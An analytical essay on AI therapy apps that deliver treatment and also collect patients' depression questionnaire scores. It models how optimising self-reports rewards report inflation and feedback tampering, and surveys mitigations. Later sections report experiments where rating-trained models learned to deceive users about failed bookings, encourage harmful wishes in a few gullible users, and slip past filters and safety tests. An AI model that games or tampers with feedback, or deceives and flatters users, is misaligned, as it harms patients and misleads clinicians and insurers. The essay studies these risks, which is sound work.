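# When the same AI system delivers a treatment and scores its outcome

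## How one system comes to treat people and score the result

Some AI systems now deliver treatments that used to need a trained person, such as talking therapy for depression or coaching for chronic pain. There is no objective test for how depressed someone is or how much their back hurts, so clinicians, researchers and insurers judge these treatments largely by patients' answers to questionnaires. In some products, the software that conducts the therapy also presents the questionnaire and stores the answers. The organisation behind the software then supplies both the treatment and the evidence that it works.

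The treating system is the AI that delivers the treatment. The operator is the organisation that runs this system and gains when its outcomes look good.

### Eight weeks with an AI therapist

Nora, an invented 67-year-old patient, has slept badly and felt flat since the winter. Her doctor has recommended an app that offers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment in which people test their gloomy beliefs against the evidence and plan small activities. An AI voice acts as the therapist. Before the first session, the app shows Nora nine questions about the past two weeks, and her answers add up to a score of 16.

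She talks with the system twice a week about her belief that she has become a burden to her daughter, and about a plan to walk with a neighbour on Thursdays. Every second week, the same app asks her the nine questions again, usually right after a conversation. In week eight her answers add up to 11. The app shows her a graph with a falling line, and the operator's database records that she has improved by five points.

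Nora may well be less depressed, but anyone who wants to check has only those two numbers, and both came through the app that was treating her.

### What the nine questions measure

The nine questions are the PHQ-9, the depression scale of the Patient Health Questionnaire, which Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues developed. Each item names a symptom, such as "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" or "Feeling tired or having little energy", and the person marks how often it has bothered them over the last two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. The scale's manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, sets the cutpoints at 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and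 20 for severe. The GAD-7, the companion scale for anxiety, has seven items with the same four answers, a range of 0 to 21, and cutpoints at 5, 10 and 15.

Nora's first answers follow the pattern of a worked example in the manual: three items at 1 point, two at 2, three at 3 and one at 0. By week eight, her scores have dropped by one point on five items (interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness and feeling bad about herself) and stayed the same on the other four. On tiredness, for example, she now marks "more than half the days" instead of "nearly every day". Together, these one-point changes are enough to move her from moderately severe depression to moderate.

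The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, treats a five-point fall as the smallest clinically meaningful improvement for anyone who starts at 10 or above. The equivalent on the GAD-7 is four points, according to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. Research gives the five-point threshold some support. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, pooled two trials with 1,122 depressed patients and compared each change in score with whether the patient reported feeling better than at the last assessment. For someone who starts at 16, as Nora did, the chance of reporting feeling better was 25% with a two-point fall, 50% with a five-point fall and 75% with a nine-point fall.

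Definitions of improvement vary. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, followed 400 primary care patients over six weeks and estimated the smallest change that patients notice at about two points, or 20% for people with moderate symptoms. Psychological therapy services in England require a fall of six points, as Bauer-Staeb and colleagues note. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention* cites two more definitions. Löwe and colleagues proposed a fall of five or more, while Kroenke and colleagues, in the original validation study, required the score to halve and finish below 10. Nora has improved by Medicare's rule, but she is one point short of the English threshold and far from meeting Kroenke's.

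Both studies of what patients notice compare one self-report, the questionnaire, with another, the patient's statement that they feel better. This is the right comparison for learning which changes matter to patients, but it cannot show when both answers have become inaccurate about the patient's condition in the same way.

### Why anyone relies on self-report

One system comes to do both jobs partly because questionnaires save time and money. In the early 1990s, the developers of the PHQ started with a two-stage instrument. Patients filled in a screening page, then a clinician asked structured follow-up questions. The follow-up took five or six minutes for a patient with no disorder and 11 or 12 for a patient with one, which was too long for busy practices. Removing the clinician solved that problem. *Normative data and psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a study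 of the Korean population, similarly argues that clinician-rated scales are the proper tool for drug trials and practice, but that they are slow and expensive, so people who screen for depression prefer questionnaires. An app saves even more, since one more questionnaire costs almost nothing.

The better reason is that the patient knows things nobody else does. Only Nora can tell whether she still enjoys her garden. Pain is the clearest case, and patients usually rate it themselves by picking a number from 0 to 10. A clinician who overruled that number would need better evidence about the pain than the patient has.

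This privileged knowledge does not cover all nine items equally. One item asks about moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed, and Nora's daughter might be a better witness to that. A bedside sensor could help assess sleep. The manual also does not base a diagnosis on the total score alone. A clinician still has to rule out normal bereavement, a history of mania and physical causes, and any sign of suicidal thoughts calls for an interview. The developers designed a cheap instrument for use alongside a clinician's judgment, so using it as the only evidence departs from that purpose.

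### Four links from Nora's mood to a decision

In ordinary talk, "outcome" can mean any of four things. The condition is Nora's depression. The self-report is the set of boxes she ticks. The score is the number somebody computes from those boxes, here 11. The use is what people then do with the number, such as when a doctor stops worrying, a developer prefers one version of the software, or an insurer pays.

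Errors can enter at every step, and self-reports often misrepresent a person's condition even when nobody has anything to gain. The PHQ instructions refer to how often symptoms have "bothered" a person, while the answer options refer to how many days the symptoms occurred. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) asked 503 members of the general public and 342 people with medium to high depression how they would answer if they had overslept nearly every day but were comfortable with it. Under the instructions, the answer is "not at all", because the oversleeping didn't bother them. Three quarters of the depressed group chose "nearly every day". When asked how they had filled in their own questionnaires, only 11.7% of that group and 21.3% of the general public reported answering in the intended way.

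A change in how someone reads the instructions can therefore change the answers even if the condition has not changed. In a trial that Young and colleagues published in July 2026, interviewers gave the questionnaires to 200 adults twice in one telephone call. For half of them, the interviewers stressed the word "bothered" the second time and explained it. According to epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026), depression scores fell by an average of 2.6 points in that half and hardly changed in the other. That drop is about half the size of Nora's improvement, and it happened without any treatment between the two questionnaires.

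Adding up a patient's self-reported answers into a single score discards information. Another patient can score 11 while sleeping well and blaming herself severely, and the total will not distinguish her from Nora. In some designs patients tick no boxes, and software computes a score from their conversation. Applying a cutoff to the score can discard more information. If the rule requires a five-point fall, 11 counts as success for Nora and 12 counts as failure, though the difference may be one tick on one item.

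Report inflation is the part of a reported improvement that exceeds the actual improvement in the condition. If Nora's depression eased by the equivalent of three points and her score fell by five, two points are inflation. This differs from the more familiar problem that patients often recover without help. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, list before-and-after PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores among the usual ways to evaluate AI mental health systems, and object that such scores cannot separate the effect of the AI from natural remission. When a patient recovers by herself, the improvement is real and the error is crediting it to the AI, whereas report inflation counts improvement that did not happen.

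### How the score gets back into the system

A patient's score can influence what the system does with the next patient in three ways. If the score is only stored in the patient's file, it has no effect on the software.

Training is the most direct way for outcome scores to shape how a model treats patients. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer can take thousands of past conversations, assign each a reward equal to the fall in the patient's PHQ-9 score over the following two weeks, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make replies like those in the high-reward conversations more likely. The developer then repeats the process with new patients. If a certain kind of reply tends to come before lower scores, the model will produce more of it, whatever caused the scores to be lower.

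Selection can also shape the app around its scores, without any training on them. Suppose the operator runs two versions that differ in the therapist's manner and in what happens just before the questionnaire. Patients improve by an average of 4.6 points on one version and 5.1 on the other. The operator keeps the better one and tests it against a new version the next month. After a dozen rounds, the scores have shaped the version that remains. The extra half point might come from relief from depression or from a warmer moment before the questions, and comparing the averages can't distinguish between them.

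Payment acts indirectly, through the operator. When an insurer pays more for patients whose scores fall, the operator has a reason to care about everything that lowers scores, including which patients to enrol, when to send the questionnaire and which version of the model to run. Medicare's ACCESS programme pays on this basis, and the organisation that treats the patient also collects the questionnaires, under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Payment can also lead to the other two routes, because an operator paid by the score has good reason to use the score for selection and training.

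None of this requires the model to intend anything. Suppose the system, by chance, sometimes reviews Nora's progress with her just before the questionnaire, and that people who have just reviewed their progress mark slightly lower numbers. Training on the score will make that habit more frequent even if the model has no information that a questionnaire exists. Under selection, the model can stay fixed while it runs, because the operator chooses the versions with better scores. Under payment, the score may never reach the model. The operator may not intend to inflate reports either. A product team that runs an honest comparison and keeps the version with the best outcomes is following good practice, but may still pick the version that inflates reports most.

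### Two products

Ash, a therapy app from Slingshot AI, comes close to Nora's arrangement. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, which converses by text or voice. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the company. Users in the study filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at the start and in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 10. The app presented the questionnaires as "an integral part of the experience" that would help users reflect and track their progress, and the data came from the company's own quality assurance. The paper describes training the model on clinicians' annotations and more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, rather than on questionnaire scores.

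Unpacked is a service from the company Limbic for Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, an AI voice agent holds 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone while clinicians oversee the care. In its pitch to groups of doctors, *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, which is partly in the future tense, Limbic says it will find the patients, enrol them, treat them and measure them "continuously on PHQ-9 and GAD-7". It tells the doctors that they will pay nothing because "CMS pays us on measured outcomes". The pitch does not specify whether the voice agent itself will administer the questionnaires.

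## Why optimising a self-report rewards changing the report

Suppose an insurer pays the operator of Nora's app for every point her PHQ-9 score falls. The operator can earn that money by improving the therapy, for instance by spending more of each session on her Thursday walks, or by influencing her answers, for instance by sending the questionnaire straight after a warm conversation. Economists have a simple model of how people divide effort between two such activities, and it can be used to calculate how much of the reported improvement will be real.

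### Treating Nora or working on her answers

Let t be effort on treatment and m effort on the answers. One unit of t eases Nora's depression by a points on the PHQ-9 scale, and her score falls by the same amount. One unit of m lowers her score by b points and does nothing for her depression. Her condition therefore improves by at and her score by at + bm, so bm is the report inflation. The operator earns w for each reported point. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, which the model represents with costs of t²/2 and m²/2. The operator's profit is

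w(at + bm) − t²/2 − m²/2

One more unit of treatment effort brings in wa and costs t, so the operator stops adding it at t = wa. The same reasoning gives m = wb. Nora's condition then improves by wa², the inflation is wb², and the real share of the reported improvement is a²/(a² + b²). With a = 2 and w = 1, the results are:

| Points per unit of answer effort (b) | Real improvement | Report inflation | Reported improvement | Real share |
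|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 31% |

The share falls quickly because of the squares. In the last row, answer effort is only one and a half times as productive as treatment effort, but inflation is more than twice the real improvement. This is because the operator puts more effort where it is more productive, and each unit of that effort also raises the score more.

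The real share of the reported improvement does not depend on the reward w, because a larger reward increases treatment and inflation in the same proportion. If the insurer doubles w, the last row becomes 8 real points and 18 points of inflation, which is still 31% real.

The same split appears in training, even though nobody is weighing effort against reward. Gradient ascent, the standard type of training algorithm, changes each of a model's weights in proportion to its effect on the reward. If one weight controls the treatment and has effect a, and another controls the answers and has effect b, a single step changes them in the ratio a to b. The share of the resulting gain that comes from real improvement is again a²/(a² + b²).

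Real improvement is 4 in every row of the table because each activity has its own separate cost. Under that assumption, inflation wastes the insurer's money and misleads Nora's doctor, but it takes no treatment away from her. She can lose treatment if both activities compete for the same minutes of a session. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, concentrate on this case, in which cost depends only on total effort. With a = 2 and b = 3, the operator earns more from every minute spent on the answers, so treatment gets none. If b were 1 instead, all the minutes would go to treatment. Many things a therapist does serve both purposes to some degree. For example, a review of Nora's progress may encourage her and also bias her next answers.

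The two-effort model simplifies Holmstrom and Milgrom's. In theirs, a principal (an employer, or here an insurer) pays an agent whose work has several parts, some easier to measure than others. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers by test scores, which may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing. Another of their examples, in which the effort is all m, is a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How much the principal loses depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

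That relationship also determines how much to pay. If a real point of improvement is worth V to the insurer, the value of treatment minus the cost of both efforts is V × wa² − w²(a² + b²)/2. This is highest when w equals V times the real share. An insurer facing b = 3 should therefore pay about 31% of what a real point is worth, and could cover the rest of the operator's costs with a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage even when some of the work can be measured well. They add that rules can replace incentives. For example, an insurer could bar the operator from choosing when the questionnaire arrives, which would lower b directly.

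### Adding a measure that the answers cannot move

Now let the insurer also pay v per point on an independent measure that responds only to the condition. Treatment effort rises to t = (w + v)a, while answer effort stays at m = wb. The real share of the improvement on the questionnaire becomes

(w + v)a² / [(w + v)a² + wb²]

With a = 2 and b = 3, the share rises from 31% to 47% when v equals w, and to 64% when v is three times w. The insurer can get this increase without spending more per real point. If it holds w + v constant and moves weight from the questionnaire to the independent measure, treatment effort stays the same and the inflation shrinks.

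The gain shrinks if the operator's answer effort also moves the second measure. Suppose each unit of answer effort moves that measure by one point, perhaps because the assessor relies partly on what Nora says. With equal weights, the share is then 40% instead of 47%. If answer effort moves both measures equally, the second measure adds nothing to the share.

Operators and clinicians care about patients as well as payments. The model can include this without new algebra, because an operator that places its own value v on each real point behaves exactly as if an insurer were paying v for it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a similar mixture into a model of AI training. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and the remaining 1 − λ reflects goals it has absorbed from its designers. *Reward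 Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with the older idea of treating the reward as an incomplete contract.

Wang and Huang prove that, whenever the evaluation covers only some of what matters and λ is above zero, the system puts too little effort into the uncovered parts. Their distortion index for each part of the task is its weight in the system's behaviour divided by its true importance. When λ = 0.5, a part that the evaluation overvalues threefold has an index of 2, and a part it ignores has an index of 0.5. For Nora, the ignored part might be her relationship with her daughter, which no PHQ-9 item asks about. The system can neglect that relationship even if every answer she gives is accurate. The theorem establishes only that some distortion exists, which could be as small as half a point. Its size depends on quantities like b and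 λ, which someone has to measure.

### Picking the version with the best scores

When the operator keeps the version with the best scores, the share of the gain that is real depends on how the versions differ. Suppose the app has many fixed versions. Their real effects vary with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of 1 point, the inflation they produce varies with an SD of 1.5, and chance adds noise with an SD of 0.5. All three are independent and follow the normal bell curve.

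The real share of an apparent advantage is the variance of the real effects divided by the total variance. Variances are squared SDs, so the total is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, and the real share is 1/3.5, or 29%. A version that looks 4 points better than average is therefore really only about 1.1 points better. Another 2.6 points of its lead are inflation and 0.3 are luck.

Testing on more patients barely helps. Even if it removed all the noise, only 1.2 points of the 4-point lead would be real, because the version's inflation is stable across samples. Removing the inflation but keeping the noise would raise the real part to 3.2 points.

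Trying more versions has the same effect as raising w in the effort model. The best-looking of 12 versions will appear about 3.0 points better than average but actually be 0.9 points better. With 100 versions, those figures rise to 4.7 and 1.3. Patients gain from the extra search, but the gap between the reported and real advantage widens from 2.2 points to 3.4.

These figures also illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone optimises the score, versions may differ little in how much they inflate it. If the SD of inflation is 0.5, a 4-point lead would contain 2.7 real points. Once the product team searches for anything that lowers scores, it will find changes in timing, tone and wording that do so. The SD of inflation then grows to 1.5, and the same 4-point lead contains 1.1 real points.

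The calculation is sensitive to two assumptions. One is that a version's real effect and its score inflation are independent. If warmth both helps patients and inflates their scores, the two are positively correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the real part of the lead to 1.4 points. If effective therapy is uncomfortable, so that patients like the most helpful versions least, the correlation is negative, and a correlation of −0.5 cuts the real part to 0.5 points. Below about −0.67, the version with the better scores is on average the worse treatment.

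The other assumption is the bell curve, which makes extreme inflation very rare. Suppose instead that one version in a hundred contains a trick worth 8 points on the questionnaire. That version will usually get the highest score, but its real effect will on average be about the same as any other version's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied such heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites. They found that a common training safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, does not solve the problem.

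### What a pass mark does

For a single patient, setting a pass mark, such as a five-point fall, doesn't change the split between treatment and inflation. With a = 2 and b = 3, the easiest way to produce a five-point fall is about 1.5 points of real improvement and 3.5 points of inflation, so the real share is again 31%.

A payment threshold changes which patients are worth the effort. Say Nora's score is 12 in week six, four points below her starting score. If she ticks one box lower on a single question, the operator earns the entire payment. For a patient whose score has fallen by nine points, further improvement earns the operator nothing, and a patient who hasn't improved at all may be too expensive to bring to the threshold. An operator that collects the questionnaire every two weeks knows which patients are in each position.

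Slightly inflating improvement near the pass mark can then raise the pass rate considerably. If falls in score average 4 points with an SD of 5, rounded to whole numbers, about 46% of patients pass and 8% miss by exactly one point. Lowering everyone's score by one point would raise the pass rate to 54%. Lowering only the scores of those who miss by one point would raise it just as much, but would move the overall average by just 0.08 points, so someone who checked the averages for signs of inflation would see almost no change.

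### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

The effort model assumes that the operator can influence the answers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use a more general method. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows between nodes show what affects what, and use it to work out which things the system could benefit from influencing. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it is trained to maximise, and the other nodes for everything else in the situation.

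In Nora's case, the decision is what the app says to her. Two chains of arrows connect that decision to the reward. One goes through her depression and then her answers, and the other goes through her answering standard and then her answers. Her answering standard includes how bad a night must be before she counts it and how much she wants to give the app good news.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as follows. Suppose the system could choose its action d a second time, only to influence X, while everything else stayed as it was under an optimal policy. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, this second choice could make the expected value of U(X_d), the utility with X set as d would set it, differ from the expected value of U. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads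 from the decision through X to the utility.

Nora's diagram has one such path through her depression, which the treatment is meant to change, and another through her answering standard. Both paths merge at her answers, so a reward that depends only on those answers cannot include one path without the other. A rating by someone who observed her condition without consulting her would not depend on her answering standard. If the assessor asks Nora how she has been, the rating again depends partly on that standard.

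The original example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. A path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks, so the system can gain by making those opinions more predictable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for such systems and finds that the graphical tests for intention are the same as those for control incentives. Both paths also remain if the decision is the operator's choice of which version to run instead of the system's choice of what to say.

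The test has limits, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It requires a correct diagram, and it shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. An arrow from the app's words to Nora's answering standard might represent an effect of a tenth of a point or of five points. The definition also leaves out side effects. An app may change how patients answer even if its reward gives it no incentive to, because eight weeks of talking about their mood changes how they describe it.

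### Gaming the measure and tampering with its source

A system can improve its score through the answers in two different ways. It games the measure when it concentrates on whatever the measure counts, without changing the measuring process. For example, an app might spend its sessions on sleep and appetite because each is a separate PHQ-9 item, while Nora's loneliness has no item of its own. A system tampers when it changes the process that produces the feedback, so that the same condition yields a different number. An app that teaches Nora to think of a bad night as "not really a problem" may have tampered with the measure by changing how she rates the same night's sleep.

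In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a case similar to the therapy one. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to increase the satisfaction they report. It may end up changing the user's preferences to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by making them more inclined to give high ratings.

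Wang and Huang make a similar distinction between two regimes. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the system shifts effort within a fixed evaluation. In the Campbell regime, it puts part of its effort into making the evaluation less accurate. They conjecture that systems cross from the first to the second above some level of capability, because a weak system gains more from working on the task than from working on the evaluator. They offer only a partial argument for this threshold, and it fits therapy poorly. The threshold exists in their model because degrading the evaluation takes resources away from the task. In therapy, the person being treated is also the measuring instrument, so the same sentence can both help them and distort their self-report, and even a weak system could tamper with the evaluation by accident.

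Tampering with a self-report is also hard to distinguish from treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy tries to change how people judge their own experiences, and a patient who is less bothered by bad nights may really have improved. The therapist therefore has to influence the judgements that the self-report records, whereas an engineer can forbid a robot to touch its own sensor.

### Training methods meant to remove the incentive

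Researchers have proposed several changes to training that would remove a system's incentive to influence its own feedback. Most come from work on recommender systems and simulated agents, so their assumptions need to be checked for patients filling in questionnaires.

The simplest idea is to penalise a system for changing its users. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed estimating and penalising the shifts in preference that recommender systems cause. This approach assumes that one can identify the unwanted shifts. It may be reasonable for a recommender to leave its users' tastes alone, but a depressed patient comes to therapy to change. If the penalty p applies to every point of change on the questionnaire, the effort model gives t = (w − p)a and m = (w − p)b. This has the same effect as lowering w by p, and the share of the change that is real stays the same. A penalty on the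 inflation alone would work well, but applying it requires measuring the inflation.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Their method lets the system affect the delicate part but doesn't reward it for doing so. For each action, the designer calculates the reward the system would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under a harmless default action.

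They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the new objective, the designer calculates every reward as though the person were still on the path. Pushing the person now gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

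For Nora, the delicate part would be her answering standard. The designer would reward the app for the score she would have given in week eight if her depression had changed as it did but her answering standard had stayed at its week-zero level. Nobody can observe that score, and a designer who could calculate it would already know the report inflation and could subtract it without a new training method. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that psychological states are hard to observe and that experiments cannot identify these effects over more than one time step, except under further assumptions that a designer can build into a simulation.

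In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest a related fix, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing the real user. This fix has the same problem. A model of how Nora answered in week zero would keep predicting a score of 16, and could predict a different score only if it had an independent reading of her depression.

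The path-specific method also assumes that the delicate part is stable, so it comes to no harm as long as nobody has an incentive to change it. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, systems competed and the best ones replaced the worst, much as an operator keeps its best version. Applying the new objective to the scores that decided this competition reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Patients' answers are probably unstable in the same way, since gratitude and practice with the questions can shift them regardless of the system's objective.

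In decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Suppose the supervisor would normally rate reply A at 5 and reply B at 4, but receiving reply C puts them in such a good mood that they add 2 to every rating. In ordinary training, C gets credit for the inflated rating it caused. With decoupling, the extra 2 points go to whichever reply the system asks about. A and B rise to 7 and 6, their order stays the same, and on average C gains nothing from causing the good mood.

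Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two movable blocks records its reward. Standard training produced agents that interfered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and averaged a true score of 1.0. One version of decoupled approval cut interference to 6% and raised the score to 13.7, while the other version interfered in 12% of episodes. For comparison, an agent trained on rewards it could not alter disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and scored 14.8. They also used a trained detector to penalise interference, but the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and interfered in 84% of episodes.

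The guarantee depends on the assumption that any corruption shifts all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise the ratings of actions of the same kind. Reassurance may well do this, if patients who receive a lot of it come to value it more. A more basic problem is that decoupling needs a judgment on a reply the system did not give, while the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, when the patient saw only the replies it did give. A clinician could rate the unused replies, but the feedback would then be the clinician's opinion rather than the patient's self-report.

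The most recent of these methods, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), accepts that substitution. It trains a system to maximise only the reward for its current step, so later rewards have no influence on what it learns. An overseer supplies the planning by adding approval for actions that seem likely to bring later benefits. The overseer must predict those benefits without looking at what happened. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

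That experiment resembles the case of an app that shifts the standard a patient uses to answer during weeks one to seven and collects the reward in week eight. MONA would remove the incentive for this slow preparation, but it does not help with hacks that fit into a single step. The paper's example is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If one step covers a whole session and the questionnaire comes at the end, the system can still raise its score by flattering the patient in the last five minutes. It can also gain by misleading the overseer.

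Therapy could meet some of MONA's requirements. Experienced therapists could read transcripts and judge which replies are likely to help, and Slingshot AI has already used clinicians' annotations to train Ash. The method would depend on how well they can predict benefit without seeing results. But an operator that trained five versions this way and kept the one with the best PHQ-9 results would again reward changing the report.

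## What models learn when trained on users' ratings

In the effort model, the real share of a reported improvement depends on b, the number of points a system gains from each unit of work on the answers. This number has to be measured by experiment, and the closest experiments used chatbots trained on users' ratings of their replies. A thumbs-up is cruder than a PHQ-9 score because it records only whether someone liked a reply, but in both cases the system's reward comes from the person it is talking to.

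### The 2024 experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in almost all of their test conversations before training.

Developers usually train chatbots by paying people to compare two replies to the same message, but ordinary users see one reply and may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from ratings of single replies. It makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.

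Williams and colleagues trained the model in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, and a second language model scored the conversations as a user would. The researchers labelled conversations with especially high scores thumbs-up and those with especially low scores thumbs-down, then used KTO to adjust the model's weights based on these labels. They stopped when the scores levelled off and studied the version with the highest score, because a developer would choose that one. The conversations began from about 128,000 machine-written situations in four settings.

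| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Booking help | Word that a booking had worked, although the booking tool always failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Advice on an action | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks so that the user would try it |
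| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. The user described a problem and a strong desire to do something harmful, and gave high ratings to replies that supported that desire. The original model gave careful advice. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and later offered tips for doing so. This surprised Williams and colleagues because, with KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated behaviour contradicted the model's safety training.

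The booking setting is the closest of the four to report inflation, because its ratings can be checked against a fact. Ratings rose even though nobody got a ticket. The simulated users could not see the failed tool call, so they based their good ratings on what the model had told them. A patient could be misled in the same way. If Nora's app told her that her sleep was clearly improving and she believed it, she could sincerely give too low a score on the next sleep question.

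### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Not all real people in therapy want encouragement for their worst ideas. Williams and colleagues expected that many would rate a difficult truth higher, so they divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded support for harmful wishes, and the others rewarded good advice. The gameable users' backgrounds included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds included hints that they made their own decisions.

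Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this without the hint about gullibility, by using other differences between the two groups' backgrounds.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the gameable 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest good advice averages 1, so training favours it. The operator would see the average rating rise by 0.04. If the operator's staff then read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a gameable user.

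A therapy app is well placed to learn this kind of targeting. A model in training usually has no information about the paid worker who will judge its reply, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average worker. An app's users, however, reveal details about themselves as they talk. After eight weeks, Nora's app would have far more information about her than the simulated backgrounds contained.

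It is unclear whether 2% is realistic for therapy patients, but some people in distress do look for agreement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies. Other users complained about such replies. One user with health anxiety said the chatbot supplied illness statistics on request and left them stuck in the same cycle of worry. The posts do not show how these people would have rated the replies at the time.

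### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of removing the harm while still training on user feedback. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The safety examples probably taught the model how to behave in other conversations without changing what earned a thumbs-up in the therapy ones.

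The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- a similar question with a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm, with a strict cutoff
- a version that kept the harmful conversations but labelled them as bad examples

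The filters often reduced harm, though none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error and was harder for the filter to recognise. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline conversations that the filter had passed as harmless.

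In the effort model, a filter reduces the benefit of the tricks it detects but not of the others. An operator that removed every conversation in which the app told Nora how to answer would still be training on conversations in which it influenced her more gently.

Standard safety tests often missed the problem as well. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language and often found no change from the original model. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original. This makes sense because general test questions rarely resemble messages from those users. Adding safety data improved the test results but left the therapy model about as harmful. An operator could therefore publish improved safety scores for a system that had not become safer.

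A language model judge could identify the openly harmful replies if it read conversations like those used in training. It was less reliable in the booking and advice settings, where the influence was subtler. Outsiders usually cannot run this check because they don't have the training conversations.

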